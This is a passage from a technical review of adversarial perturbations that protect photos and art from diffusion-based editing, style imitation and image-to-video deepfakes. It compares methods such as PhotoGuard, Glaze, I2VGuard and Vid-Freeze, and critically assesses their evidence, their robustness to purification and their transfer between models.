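where $y$ is a target picture and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. Their experiments on Van Gogh's paintings, with a budget of 17/255, show why one term may not be enough. They scored the results by precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. Against textual inversion, the denoising loss alone cut precision from 0.90 to 0.02. Against DreamBooth it managed only 0.38, while the encoder loss alone reached 0.26 and the default combination 0.10. Their explanation is plausible: DreamBooth changes the denoising network, so a perturbation computed on the old network loses its target, but most fine-tuning leaves the VAE as it was.

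The choice of target picture also affected protection. A plain black target protected least, with a precision of 0.28 against DreamBooth, compared with 0 for a high-contrast photo of a building, so PhotoGuard's grey target was probably a poor choice too. All of these results come from one painter's work.

Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago with more than a million downloads, also targets the VAE. It makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as a Monet redone in the style of Picasso, then perturbs the original so that its latent resembles that of the copy. A model trained on the protected pictures should learn the wrong style. Glaze limits the perturbation by LPIPS, the perceptual score, rather than by a fixed limit on the change to each colour value. Anti-DreamBooth protects people by perturbing their photos to raise the denoising loss, so that a model fine-tuned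 on the photos fails to learn the face.

### Masks, instructions and attention

PhotoGuard's perturbations are less effective when the adversary draws their own mask. In masked editing, the user marks the part of the photo to keep and the model receives only that part, so any perturbation outside it is lost. An adversary who wants to show a politician in handcuffs needs to keep only the face, and nobody can know in advance exactly how they will outline it.

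Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, designed a perturbation for this case. They noticed that inpainting models behave oddly at the start of denoising. An ordinary diffusion model begins with rough shapes and adds detail later, but an inpainting model draws a recognisable face at the very first step, presumably because its training taught it to copy the kept region. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that step:

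$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{M} \left\| n_\theta(x_T;\, T,\, M,\, x+\delta) \right\|_2^2$$

where $x_T$ is pure noise, $T$ the first denoising step and $M$ a mask. (The network also receives a prompt, omitted here.) The loss simply makes the network's first prediction as large as possible. At each PGD step the method shrinks the outline of the mask by a random amount, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact shape.

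To test it, they assembled 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, with five masks and ten prompts each, for a total of 2,100 edits. Every method had the same computing time and a perturbation budget of 16/255. One of their scores measures how well the edit matches the change the prompt asked for, so a lower score means better protection. With the mask used to compute the perturbation, unprotected pictures scored 24.4, PhotoGuard 21.2 and DiffusionGuard 19.0. With the four other masks, the scores were 24.3, 23.3 and 21.8. PhotoGuard lost about 70% of its effect when the mask changed, and DiffusionGuard lost more than half despite its random outlines. AdvDM, which spreads its perturbation over the whole picture, scored 24.27 with those masks, compared with 24.29 for unprotected pictures.

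AdvPaint also deals with masked editing, but attacks the network's attention instead of its first prediction. *Structure Disruption* (2025) takes this further by attacking the queries in self-attention, the mechanism through which parts of a picture draw on one another. It argues that this does more to stop the model from forming a coherent image. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) handles unknown masks by varying the mask during the computation, much as DiffusionGuard does.

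Attention also connects a picture with its prompt. Lo, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Distraction is All You Need*, attacked this link because disrupting a few attention layers takes much less memory than backpropagating through a chain of denoising steps. Ozden and colleagues object that the method relies on a fixed prompt, which the adversary can change. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) uses a perturbation that disrupts both the attention that determines where an edit goes and the noise prediction that carries it out.

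Newer editors such as InstructPix2Pix follow an instruction like "make it snow" and don't need a mask. EditShield protects photos against these editors. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), EditShield pushes the photo's latent as far as possible from the original, without a particular target.

### Speed and transfer

All of these methods solve a new optimisation problem for every picture. Ozden and colleagues instead trained a network once, on 800 photos of people, to produce perturbations directly. During training, the network perturbs a photo and Stable Diffusion edits the result. Two losses then adjust the network, one to keep the perturbation faint and the other to make the edited area come out black. The expensive backpropagation through Stable Diffusion happens only in training. Afterwards DiffVax protects a new photo in 0.07 seconds. (The abstract puts the speed-up at 250,000 times, but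 the paper's own timings give about 13,000 against PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.)

On photos it hadn't seen in training, DiffVax changed the edits about as much as the diffusion attack did, with an SSIM of 0.526 against 0.523. It was clearly better at stopping the model from following the prompt. Edits of photos protected by DiffVax scored 24.2 for how well they matched the prompt, compared with 29.3 for the diffusion attack and 31.6 for random noise. The 67 participants in a study also ranked the DiffVax edits as the least realistic. DiffVax probably isn't the first network of its kind, although its paper suggests it is, since *My Art My Choice* (2023) had already described a model that learns to protect any given picture.

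Other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed per picture or to prepare for edits that the owner can't foresee. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computes a single perturbation that can be added to many pictures. The perturbation carries the features of another subject so that the model misreads what is in the picture. In *SPIN* (October 2026), which aims to protect against unknown instructions, Gu, Zhang and colleagues point out that later denoising steps can repair damage done at an intermediate step. Their method estimates the finished edit in one step from a partly denoised picture, does this for several random variations, and pushes the average estimate away from the edit of the clean photo. This comes close to the aim of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack without computing gradients through a long chain of steps.

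Making these defenses transfer between models has proved harder than making them fast. Choi and colleagues computed perturbations on one version of Stable Diffusion's inpainting model and tested them on its successor, which Stability AI had trained from scratch. They found that DiffusionGuard still worked but PhotoGuard didn't. Ozden and colleagues ran a similar test between versions 1.5 and 2 and reported that PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard both failed completely, while DiffVax still worked. Each team found that only its own method transferred. Differences in set-up may explain the conflicting results for DiffusionGuard, but there is no way to tell without a shared test. Both teams also tested transfer only within the Stable Diffusion family. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) still lists failure on unseen or differently built models as a key unsolved problem.

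*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that perturbations, including some designed to transfer, are ineffective against commercial image-editing systems, the kind most people use. It proposes trying to make the service's moderation filter refuse the photo instead of trying to spoil the edit. This can only help where there is a filter, and someone who runs an open model at home can run it without one.

### How well the protections survive

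Protection that works in the laboratory may fail if an adversary processes the photo first. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that when Stable Diffusion recreates a picture without any prompt, the result looks much like the original if the picture is clean but visibly different if it is protected. They used this inconsistency to guide a purification method.

To test purification against Glaze, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an artist's work and checked whether a classifier put the artist's style among its top three predictions for each new picture. It did so 91% of the time with clean training pictures, about 42% with protected ones and 87% after purification. They also tried adding a term to Glaze's loss to make protected pictures reconstruct properly, but the classifier still recognised the style 82% of the time after purification. It is hard to protect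 a picture and have it reconstruct properly, because the perturbation works by making the model encode the picture incorrectly.

They concluded that protections against editing were even more fragile, since ordinary JPEG compression did about as well as their own method at removing them. Their scores alone don't quite show this, because purification raised the similarity between edits of PhotoGuard-protected photos and edits of clean ones only from 14.2 to 15.6 decibels. Later tests by Ozden and colleagues are more convincing. After JPEG compression, photos with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack scored 32.5 for how well the edit matched the prompt, slightly above the 31.6 for random noise, so the protection was effectively lost. DiffusionGuard scored 31.5 after compression. DiffVax went from 24.2 to 26.1 and kept most of its effect, probably because its perturbations are broad, smooth changes,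 while JPEG mainly discards fine detail. *BlurGuard* (2025) and *DCT-Shield* propose other perturbations designed to withstand processing.

Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, disputed the IMPRESS results. They argued that automatic scores are a poor guide to style and that only people can judge it. They also said that purification had little effect on images by living artists whose work was not already in the model's training data. The second point is a good one, because a model trained on hundreds of Monets may produce a decent Monet no matter how badly the fine-tuning goes.

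Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) answered both objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, applied processing tools that already existed when the protections came out, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. People then compared each imitation with one from a model fine-tuned on unprotected art, and chose the one with the better style or quality. They should choose the imitation of protected art half the time if a protection does nothing, and almost never if it works perfectly. With the most effective processing, the median across artists was above 40% for all three protections. Contemporary artists (43.5%) were no safer than historical ones (42.2%).

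Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it. People preferred the imitation of Glaze-protected art about 30% of the time, whereas the original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between two fine-tuning scripts. This finding probably matters more for I2V research than the purification results do, because it means an adversary can defeat a protection by accident, by using different software.

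One limitation of the study is that its judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the team approached didn't want to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. The sample of ten artists was also small, and protection varied a lot between them. Hönig and colleagues found that the newer version 2.0 of both Glaze and Mist failed against the same methods, but Glaze 2.1, which its developers released after receiving the results, specifically resists them.

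Glaze 2.1 probably doesn't solve the problem. Artists, like the owners of photographs, can't update the protection on copies already in circulation, and a forger can try several methods and keep the best result.

If JPEG compression is enough to defeat these tools, the site that hosts a photo may defeat them by compressing it, without any effort from the adversary. That would weaken the argument that PhotoGuard was only meant to make misuse harder, and that a lazy adversary may not bother to process a photo.

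### What the still-image attacks left out

By 2026, researchers had attacked nearly every part of a still-image editor.

| Method | Misuse it should prevent | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Editing | VAE |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Editing | Whole process, including the prompt |
| AdvDM | Imitation by textual inversion | Denoising loss |
| Mist | Imitation by textual inversion or DreamBooth | Denoising loss and VAE |
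| Glaze | Imitation of a style by fine-tuning | VAE |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Imitation of a person by fine-tuning | Denoising loss |
| EditShield | Editing by instruction | VAE |
| Lo and colleagues' method | Editing by prompt | Attention between picture and text |
| DiffusionGuard | Masked editing | First denoising step |
| AdvPaint | Masked editing | Attention |
| DiffVax | Masked editing, editing by instruction | Whole process, through a trained network |

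All of these attacks are designed for models that output a single image. An I2V model generates dozens of frames, and a perturbation that ruins the first may leave the rest usable. None of the losses in the table depends on later frames or on motion, so the attacks are not optimized to make the damage last or to freeze the video.

Stable Diffusion's VAE encodes a single picture, and the encoder attack can move the entire latent towards its target. Wan's 3D causal VAE also encodes the blank frames that follow the photo, and computing a perturbation on Stable Diffusion's VAE leaves those frames out.

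Inpainting models, like I2V models, use the source photo throughout generation. An inpainting model receives the kept part of the photo at every denoising step, which DiffusionGuard exploits. But it completes a single picture, in which the kept region stays where it was. In a video the face turns and moves, so the model has to locate the relevant parts of the photo again for each later frame, through attention. The attention-based attacks on editors disrupt links within a picture, or between a picture and its prompt, but not links between frames.

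DiffVax extends to video, but only to editing existing clips, where the owner can perturb every frame. Researchers have since run AdvDM and Mist against I2V models and adapted PhotoGuard to Wan, but the first protections designed for video generators needed their own loss functions.

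## I2VGuard and the first attacks on video generators

Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) encodes a source photo with both CLIP and a variational autoencoder (VAE). *VGMShield* (Pang, Zhang and Wang, 2024), the first protection designed for a video generator, searches for a perturbation to the photo that makes both encoders encode it incorrectly.

### VGMShield

Most of VGMShield concerns detecting fake videos and tracing them to the model that made them. The perturbation is its third part, and there are two versions. The *directed* version needs a target picture $\tilde{x}$, which the photo's owner has to choose, and solves

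$$\arg\min_{\hat{x}} \; \|E_1(\hat{x}) - E_1(\tilde{x})\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|E_2(\hat{x}) - E_2(\tilde{x})\|_1 + \lambda_2\big[\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original photo, $\hat{x}$ the protected copy, $E_1$ the CLIP encoder and $E_2$ the VAE's encoder. Both weights are 1. The first two terms pull the photo's encodings towards those of the target, and the terms in brackets keep the photo looking as it did. The *undirected* version has no target. It pushes both encodings as far as it can from those of the original photo.

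Pang and colleagues describe $E_1$ as the model's understanding of space and $E_2$ as its understanding of time. The second label is misleading because $E_2$ is the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which processes one image at a time. VGMShield is therefore close to PhotoGuard's encoder attack with a CLIP term added, and its loss doesn't depend on motion. It still affected motion in the main example, a photo of a rocket launch, where a budget of 4/255 was enough to leave the rocket hanging in mid-air while the clouds behind it kept moving.

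The team also uploaded protected photos to two commercial services, Gen-2 and Pika. These are the smallest budgets, out of 2, 4, 8 and 16, at which each version worked:

| | SVD | Gen-2 | Pika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 4/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Undirected | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Baseline from still-image work | Never | 16/255 | Never |

The results on commercial services would be impressive if the evidence were better. Pang and colleagues recorded each result only as a success or a failure, and they counted some weak results as successes. On Gen-2, they counted the undirected version as a success because it distorted the launch base, though it hardly changed the rocket's motion. On Pika, the rocket barely moved even without protection, so the directed version's success at 8/255 depends on the smoke staying still. The baseline worked on Gen-2 but never on SVD, which is hard to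 explain if the team computed it on SVD's own encoders.

The directed version was stronger, but it left faint traces of the target image in the photo's sky. It also works best when the target shares most of the photo's scene but has a different main object, so someone has to find a suitable target for each photo.

### DORMANT

Seven months later, *Dormant* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with a more specialised kind of generator, used for pose-driven animation. It takes a photo of a person and a sequence of poses, which software can extract from footage of somebody else, and generates a video of the person in the photo going through those poses. An adversary can use one photo of a politician and a clip of a dancer to generate a video of the politician dancing.

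These generators extract features of the person's appearance from the photo and use them to guide every frame. Zhou and colleagues argue that shifting SVD's encodings, as VGMShield does, damages those features too little to hide who the person is and has limited effect on generators that aren't based on SVD.

DORMANT's loss therefore has more parts. Some terms push the photo's latent and appearance features away from the originals, so that the generator gets the person's appearance wrong. Another term is meant to make the generated frames differ from the photo and from one another. An LPIPS term keeps the perturbation faint. Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) also uses randomly altered copies of the photo, which helps the perturbation survive processing, and momentum from earlier steps, which helps it transfer.

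Zhou and colleagues assumed a much tougher adversary than Pang and colleagues did. The adversary suspects that the photo is protected and can process it before using it. The photo's owner has no access to the adversary's model and computes the perturbation on public surrogates. The team tested DORMANT on eight animation methods, against five ordinary transformations and six purification methods, and on six commercial services, and found it effective throughout. These results are far stronger evidence than a single rocket example, but they mostly concern generators that follow poses, though the team also tried four other image-to-video (I2V) methods.

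### Was I2VGuard the first?

Gui, Guo and colleagues presented *I2VGuard* at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2025. In the abstract, they describe it as the first work, to their knowledge, to "explore adversarial attacks on image-to-video generation for security purposes".

The dates contradict this claim. Pang and colleagues posted VGMShield on 20 February 2024, about sixteen months before the conference. They revised the paper in July 2025, after the conference, but the original already contained both versions of the attack. Specialists knew about VGMShield by September 2024, when Zhou and colleagues named it as the only existing protection against malicious I2V generation. The claim is still wrong with the qualifier "for security purposes", since the purpose of both earlier methods was to prevent misuse.

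More narrowly, I2VGuard may well be the first method to attack the exchange of information between frames in a general-purpose I2V model, and later work took up this part of it. VGMShield attacks only the encoders, and DORMANT's loss on the frames was meant for pose-driven animation.

### Protecting a whole clip

A separate line of research protects the videos people post, rather than their photos. It shows how much an owner loses by controlling only one frame.

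Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed *PRIME* to stop people from editing posted clips, for example to add nudity or swap one person for another. Video-editing models keep frames consistent by letting each frame draw on the others through attention, so a clean frame can repair a perturbed one. The owner therefore has to perturb every frame. Perturbing 40 frames took 20,500 seconds (about 5.7 hours) with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and 1,700 seconds (about 28 minutes) with PRIME. PRIME saves time by giving each frame a very different target image, which speeds up the early steps, and by stopping when further steps bring little improvement. It also gives consecutive frames different targets to make the edited clip flicker.

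In PRIME's tests, viewers rated the quality of violent and sexual edits at 2.99 out of 5 without protection and 1.54 with it. For swapped identities, the ratings were 3.17 and 2.44. (PRIME's authors also say that protected clips keep 8% more data after compression than PhotoGuard's, but their own bitrates give 1.7%.)

PRIME still computes each frame's perturbation more or less separately. In *VideoGuard*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised all the frames together and added a term for motion. They represent motion by the differences between successive latents, $z_2 - z_1$, $z_3 - z_2$ and so on. On three video editors, subject consistency fell from 89.45 to 79.08 and motion smoothness from 89.82 to 80.73. They too call their method a first, though they word the claim to exclude frame-by-frame methods.

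Someone protecting a photograph can change far fewer values than someone protecting a finished video. SVD generates 25 frames of 1024 by 576 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each frame holds about 1.77 million values and the whole clip about 44.2 million. The photograph's owner can change only the 1.77 million values in the photo, or 4% of the clip's total, and the model generates the rest. The share is 2% for CogVideoX's 49 frames and about 1.2% for Wan's 81 frames.

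These percentages exaggerate the disadvantage somewhat. The photo is the model's main source for what the person looks like, and SVD attaches a copy of it to every frame, so the perturbation enters the network 25 times. CogVideoX and Wan supply the photo only once. Clean frames also can't repair the damage, because the adversary has none.

Controlling every frame brings difficulties of its own. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, studied the 3D causal VAEs of LTX-2.3 and Wan 2.2. They used PGD to find a perturbation for all 25 frames of a clip at once, by maximising

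$$\|\mathcal{E}(V+\xi) - \mathcal{E}(V)\|_2^2$$

where $V$ is the clip, $\xi$ the perturbation and $\mathcal{E}$ the VAE's encoder. The VAE could no longer reconstruct the clip. But when they cut the protected clip down to its last nine frames, most of the protection disappeared, and the same perturbation did nothing for a different clip. PGD had fitted it to one particular sequence of frames.

The same study has the clearest evidence that protecting a clip and protecting a photo are different problems. An adversary who finds a clip of someone can fine-tune a video model on it or give a single frame to an I2V model. The perturbation fitted to each clip protected almost perfectly against fine-tuning, reducing identity similarity (ISM) from 0.623 for clean clips to 0.001. It gave little protection against I2V generation from a single extracted frame, where ISM fell only from 0.628 for a clean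 frame to 0.534.

Even the protection against fine-tuning was fragile, since averaging neighbouring frames brought ISM back up to 0.463. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues use 15 clips of each person to compute a nine-frame pattern, which they repeat along any new clip. They train the pattern to survive averaging and make each of its frames resemble the earlier ones. This gave an ISM of 0.160 against fine-tuning and 0.275 against I2V generation, so protection is somewhat weaker on the untouched clip but much better for single frames. Their perturbation budget of 0.1 is more than three times I2VGuard's, if both teams measure colour on the same scale.

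### How I2VGuard works

I2VGuard can affect the other 24 frames only through the model. It first generates a clip from the clean photo and keeps the clip's latents as a reference. It then adds noise to these latents and has the network predict the original frames from them twice, once with the latent of the clean photo and once with that of the perturbed copy. Comparing the two runs shows what the perturbation changes inside the network, which Gui and colleagues attack at three points.

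The *spatial attack* acts on the VAE's encoder. It moves the photo's latent towards a lower-quality target, so the model starts from a degraded picture. This part of I2VGuard comes most directly from PhotoGuard.

The *temporal attack* targets the layers that pass information between frames. In SVD, each position in the picture attends to the same position in the other frames. For 25 frames, this gives a 25-by-25 table of weights, where each row lists how much one frame draws on each of the 25. In the clean clip, most of the weight in frame 12's row might fall on frames 11 to 13, which would keep a cheek looking the same from one frame to the next. The attack perturbs the photo so that the table differs from the one the clean photo produces. A model with full attention, such as CogVideoX, has no separate layers for time, so the weights between frames are only part of a much larger table.

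The *diffusion attack* acts on the network's prediction. It steers the predicted frames away from the original clip with a contrastive loss, which pulls a result towards some examples and away from others. Gui and colleagues added this attack to make the method work across different models.

The supplement to *I2VGuard* lists 50 epochs of optimisation and a budget of 0.03, but does not give the scale. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 7.7 levels out of 255. If they run from −1 to 1, as in many diffusion models, it is about 3.8. Both are less than half of the 16 levels that most I2V papers allow, which should count in the method's favour when comparing its scores with those of later methods. The supplement also recommends adjusting the settings for each case, which is reasonable in a laboratory but a lot of work for someone who wants to post a holiday photo.

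### What I2VGuard achieved

Gui and colleagues scored the clips on four measures that VBench also uses. In this table lower scores mean stronger protection, and the figure after each ± is the spread between clips. (The supplement calls it a variance, but it is probably a standard deviation.)

| Measure | SVD, original photo | SVD, random noise | SVD, I2VGuard | CogVideoX, original photo | CogVideoX, I2VGuard |
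|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 95.86 ± 2.62 | 94.93 ± 3.58 | 91.57 ± 3.95 | 97.02 ± 1.96 | 93.50 ± 3.58 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.90 ± 1.43 | 97.69 ± 1.32 | 97.18 ± 1.21 | 99.19 ± 0.27 | 97.97 ± 0.32 |
| Aesthetic quality | 56.76 ± 4.75 | 56.48 ± 5.02 | 53.42 ± 4.93 | 59.94 ± 5.53 | 53.95 ± 5.62 |
| Image quality | 67.28 ± 6.18 | 67.31 ± 6.52 | 64.38 ± 8.23 | 67.60 ± 6.49 | 65.24 ± 9.85 |

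On SVD, I2VGuard's computed perturbation lowered subject consistency by 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for random noise. But the effect is small next to the differences between clips. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one protected clip in seven on SVD, and one in six on CogVideoX, keeps its subject more consistent than the average unprotected clip. The spread of scores grows by half or more on both models once the photos are protected, so the protection may well be effective for some photos and do very little for others.

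Motion smoothness on SVD fell by only 0.7 points, which is disappointing for a method whose main novelty is an attack on motion. Gui and colleagues say the temporal attack can cause unnatural shifts even when the scores stay high, and they show a dog whose head blurs as it moves. This is plausible, but it means their argument depends mostly on examples.

More revealing are the scores on SVD when Gui and colleagues left out one attack at a time:

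| Measure | Without spatial attack | Without temporal attack | Without diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 94.72 ± 3.67 | 93.74 ± 3.87 | 93.43 ± 4.30 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.62 ± 1.35 | 97.56 ± 1.37 | 97.53 ± 1.39 |
| Aesthetic quality | 56.28 ± 5.31 | 54.80 ± 5.35 | 55.44 ± 5.65 |
| Image quality | 66.68 ± 6.90 | 65.98 ± 7.70 | 67.05 ± 7.33 |

Without the spatial attack, the temporal and diffusion attacks, both designed for video, lowered subject consistency practically no more than random noise did. Gui and colleagues suggest that the perturbation is more uniform without the spatial attack, so the encoder filters part of it out. The other two attacks do help when combined with the spatial attack. Removing the temporal attack reduces the 4.3-point drop by 2.2 points, and removing the diffusion attack reduces it by 1.9. The newer attacks therefore depend on the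 spatial attack, which targets the encoder and came from still-image work, to reach the rest of the network. All of these results are for SVD, whose encoder is itself a still-image encoder.

### Frozen clips, quiet scenes and compression

According to the supplement, Gui and colleagues excluded clips with extremely high subject consistency and motion smoothness from the scores, because these indicate a static video. Frozen clips would distort the averages. For example, if one in ten protected clips had frozen, with a consistency of 99.5, including them would have raised the average on SVD from 91.57 to about 92.4 and reduced the drop from 4.3 points to 3.5.

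But some photo owners would welcome a frozen clip, and *Vid-Freeze* (2025) is designed to produce one. Excluding frozen clips makes I2VGuard's average look better but may discard some of its best results. Counting the frozen clips for protected and unprotected photos would have been more useful than either average.

I2VGuard also has trouble with scenes with little motion. According to the supplement, these account for most failures, because there is little to disrupt. In other cases the attack removes the motion altogether. In the supplement's example of a woman dropping a cup, she stays almost still in the protected version, with odd textures around her hand. The weakness with low-motion scenes matters because a convincing fake of a real person often needs very little movement, and a video of someone talking to the camera can do a lot of harm.

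The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Gui and colleagues present example frames in which a protected photo still disrupts motion after JPEG compression at 60% quality, and after they add random noise with a standard deviation of 10. They use the same random seed for all the frames and report no scores for these tests. They also tested a denoising network, NAFNet, but they included it in the optimisation, so the perturbation had already adapted to it, and an adversary could use a different denoiser. Tests of DORMANT against eleven kinds of processing had come out nine months earlier, and other researchers had found that JPEG compression removed the effect of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, so a few example frames are not enough to show that I2VGuard's protection would survive an upload.

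The poster for I2VGuard calls the method "model-agnostic", while the abstract restricts its aim to white-box models. These descriptions are consistent if "model-agnostic" means that a photo's owner can run I2VGuard on many different models, computing a new perturbation for each. That is useful for research, but it doesn't mean that a perturbation computed on SVD will transfer to CogVideoX and protect the photo there too.

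### Does it work only on Stable Video Diffusion?

Long and colleagues, who developed the later method Immune2V, write that I2VGuard shows clear improvements only on SVD, with marginal gains on newer models like CogVideoX. They attribute the smaller gains to the robustness of modern 3D VAEs, an explanation they credit to I2VGuard's developers.

The published averages don't support calling the gains on CogVideoX marginal unless those on SVD are marginal too. Subject consistency fell by 4.3 points on SVD and 3.5 on CogVideoX, and image quality fell by 2.9 and 2.4. The other two measures fell more on CogVideoX: motion smoothness by 1.2 points, against 0.7 on SVD, and aesthetic quality by 6.0, against 3.3. The drop in motion smoothness on CogVideoX is also more than four times the spread between its unprotected clips, which makes it the most distinct effect in the table.

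Long and colleagues may still be right about how the method performs in practice. They had a competing method to promote, but they also had reason to look closely at how I2VGuard behaves on newer models, and four averages can easily miss a clip that looks fine to a person. "Improvements" could also refer to I2VGuard's lead over simpler perturbations. The published figures don't show whether it has such a lead on CogVideoX, because they include random noise only for SVD. If noise alone lowered CogVideoX's scores by two or three points, it would account for most of I2VGuard's apparent effect on that model.

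A perturbed photo can still disrupt a 3D VAE. Huang and colleagues perturbed single images against the VAEs of LTX-2.3 and Wan 2.2, and the reconstructions came out nearly black. When they perturbed each frame of a clip separately with the same method, the early frames broke down but the picture gradually recovered in the later ones. It stayed black when they repeated one perturbed frame throughout, so the recovery depends on the VAE combining information from frames that differ. They had full access to the encoder and a larger budget than Gui and colleagues, which may account for some of the damage to single images. Still, their result suggests that with newer models, making the damage last is harder than disrupting the encoding of the photo.

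## Vid-Freeze and other attacks on motion

An attack can make its damage last for a whole clip by stopping the motion. If every frame repeats the photo, the adversary gets a video that shows nothing new. I2VGuard's developers left static clips out of their averages. Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore instead made static clips the goal of *Vid-Freeze*, first posted in September 2025. They argue that a distorted clip can still do harm because the person in it may visibly do what the prompt asked for.

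### How Vid-Freeze works

Chowdhury and colleagues first ran an experiment without any perturbation. In the later blocks of Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), they overwrote the temporal layers' tables of attention weights so that every frame drew only on the first frame, and the resulting clips were still or nearly still.

For SVD, the perturbation tries to produce the same tables from outside by minimising

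$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freeze}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|A^{(\ell)} - A_{\text{tgt}}\right\|_F^2$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights in temporal layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of such layers, and $A_{\text{tgt}}$ is a table with ones in the first column and zeros everywhere else. The squared norm is the sum of all the squared entries.

CogVideoX has no separate layers for time, and a target that favoured the first frame worked less well there. Its loss has no target and simply shrinks the attention weights across the layers:

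$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freeze}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|A^{(\ell)}\right\|_F^2$$

The weights in each row must add up to one, so the attack can only spread them more evenly, not shrink them all to zero. If a token gives weights of 0.88 to a face and 0.12 to a wall, the squares add up to 0.79, while two weights of 0.5 give 0.50, the lowest possible total. Fully even weights would give every token the same average of the whole clip, which ought to produce a blur rather than a sharp still. In the experiments, however, attention shifted towards the first frame and the clip froze. The support for this loss is therefore experimental, with little theory behind it.

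For SVD, the attack averages the loss over different frame rates and motion strengths, which the adversary can choose. Without this averaging, the clips contained about eleven times as much motion. For CogVideoX, the team computed the perturbation with either an empty prompt or a caption of the photo. Both versions froze the clips, but the caption worked slightly better.

### How well it freezes a clip

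Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on 100 photos per model, chosen from a pool of 300 because they gave clean, natural motion when unprotected. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). People rated the protection from 0 to 5.

| Model and photo | Optical flow | Subject consistency | Change to the photo (LPIPS) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
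| CogVideoX, original | 0.647 | 0.990 | – | – |
| CogVideoX, I2VGuard | 2.480 | 0.961 | 0.335 | 2.9 |
| CogVideoX, Vid-Freeze | 0.050 | 0.989 | 0.282 | 4.9 |
| SVD, original | 4.096 | 0.980 | – | – |
| SVD, I2VGuard | 2.246 | 0.974 | 0.213 | 3.4 |
| SVD, Vid-Freeze | 0.168 | 0.990 | 0.223 | 4.5 |

Average optical flow fell by 92% on CogVideoX and 96% on SVD, and some of what remained on SVD was flicker rather than movement. (The paper's first version described a test on 50 images, with ratings of 4.6 for Vid-Freeze and 2.2 for the next best method.)

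The comparison with I2VGuard is less certain than it looks because I2VGuard's code isn't public, so the Samsung team wrote their own version. On CogVideoX, their version changed the photos by 0.335 on LPIPS, compared with 0.09 in IPV-Bench's tests at the same nominal budget. The two versions may well differ in other ways too.

Vid-Freeze noticeably alters the photo, with an LPIPS of 0.282, closer to Mist's score in those tests than to I2VGuard's. Someone who wants to post a flattering portrait might not accept that. A smaller budget would reduce the change, and on CogVideoX 4/255 was enough to freeze the clips. Chowdhury and colleagues write that many photos stayed protected at budgets "down to 2 pixels". They mean a change of up to two brightness levels per pixel across the whole photo, since the same passage gives budgets from 4 to 24 in the same unit.

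SVD needed a budget of at least 8/255 for reliable freezing because it adds noise to the photo before using it, which partly masks the perturbation. The protection survived JPEG compression down to 65% quality on CogVideoX but only down to 85% on SVD. Many sites compress photos to below 85% quality.

To stay within 80 GB of graphics memory, the team computed the perturbation on shortened clips of at most nine frames for CogVideoX and 16 for SVD. They had full access to both models and did not show that a perturbation computed on one would freeze the video generated by the other.

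### MEDUSA and the rank of attention

For SVD, Vid-Freeze targets one particular frozen state, in which every frame copies the first. In *MEDUSA* (ICML 2026), Yu, Zha and colleagues identify a more general property of still clips, which is that the table of attention weights between frames has collapsed to rank one.

Three frames are enough to show what this means. Each row below lists how much one frame draws on frames 1, 2 and 3:

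$$A_{\text{moving}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{still}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If one spot in the picture has a brightness of 10, 20 and 30 in the three frames, the first table gives the frames 13, 20 and 27, so the spot still brightens over time. The second gives all three frames 15, so the brightness no longer changes. A matrix has rank one when every row is a multiple of the same row. Since each row of attention weights adds up to one, the rows of a rank-one table must be identical, and every frame receives the same content.

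Rank jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. MEDUSA instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each independent direction. A rank-one matrix has only one singular value above zero. The nuclear norm is 2.4 for the first table and about 1.17 for the second. Vid-Freeze's target also has rank one, but for three frames its nuclear norm is 1.73. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every frame draws equally on all three. MEDUSA therefore leaves the model free to freeze on any mixture of frames.

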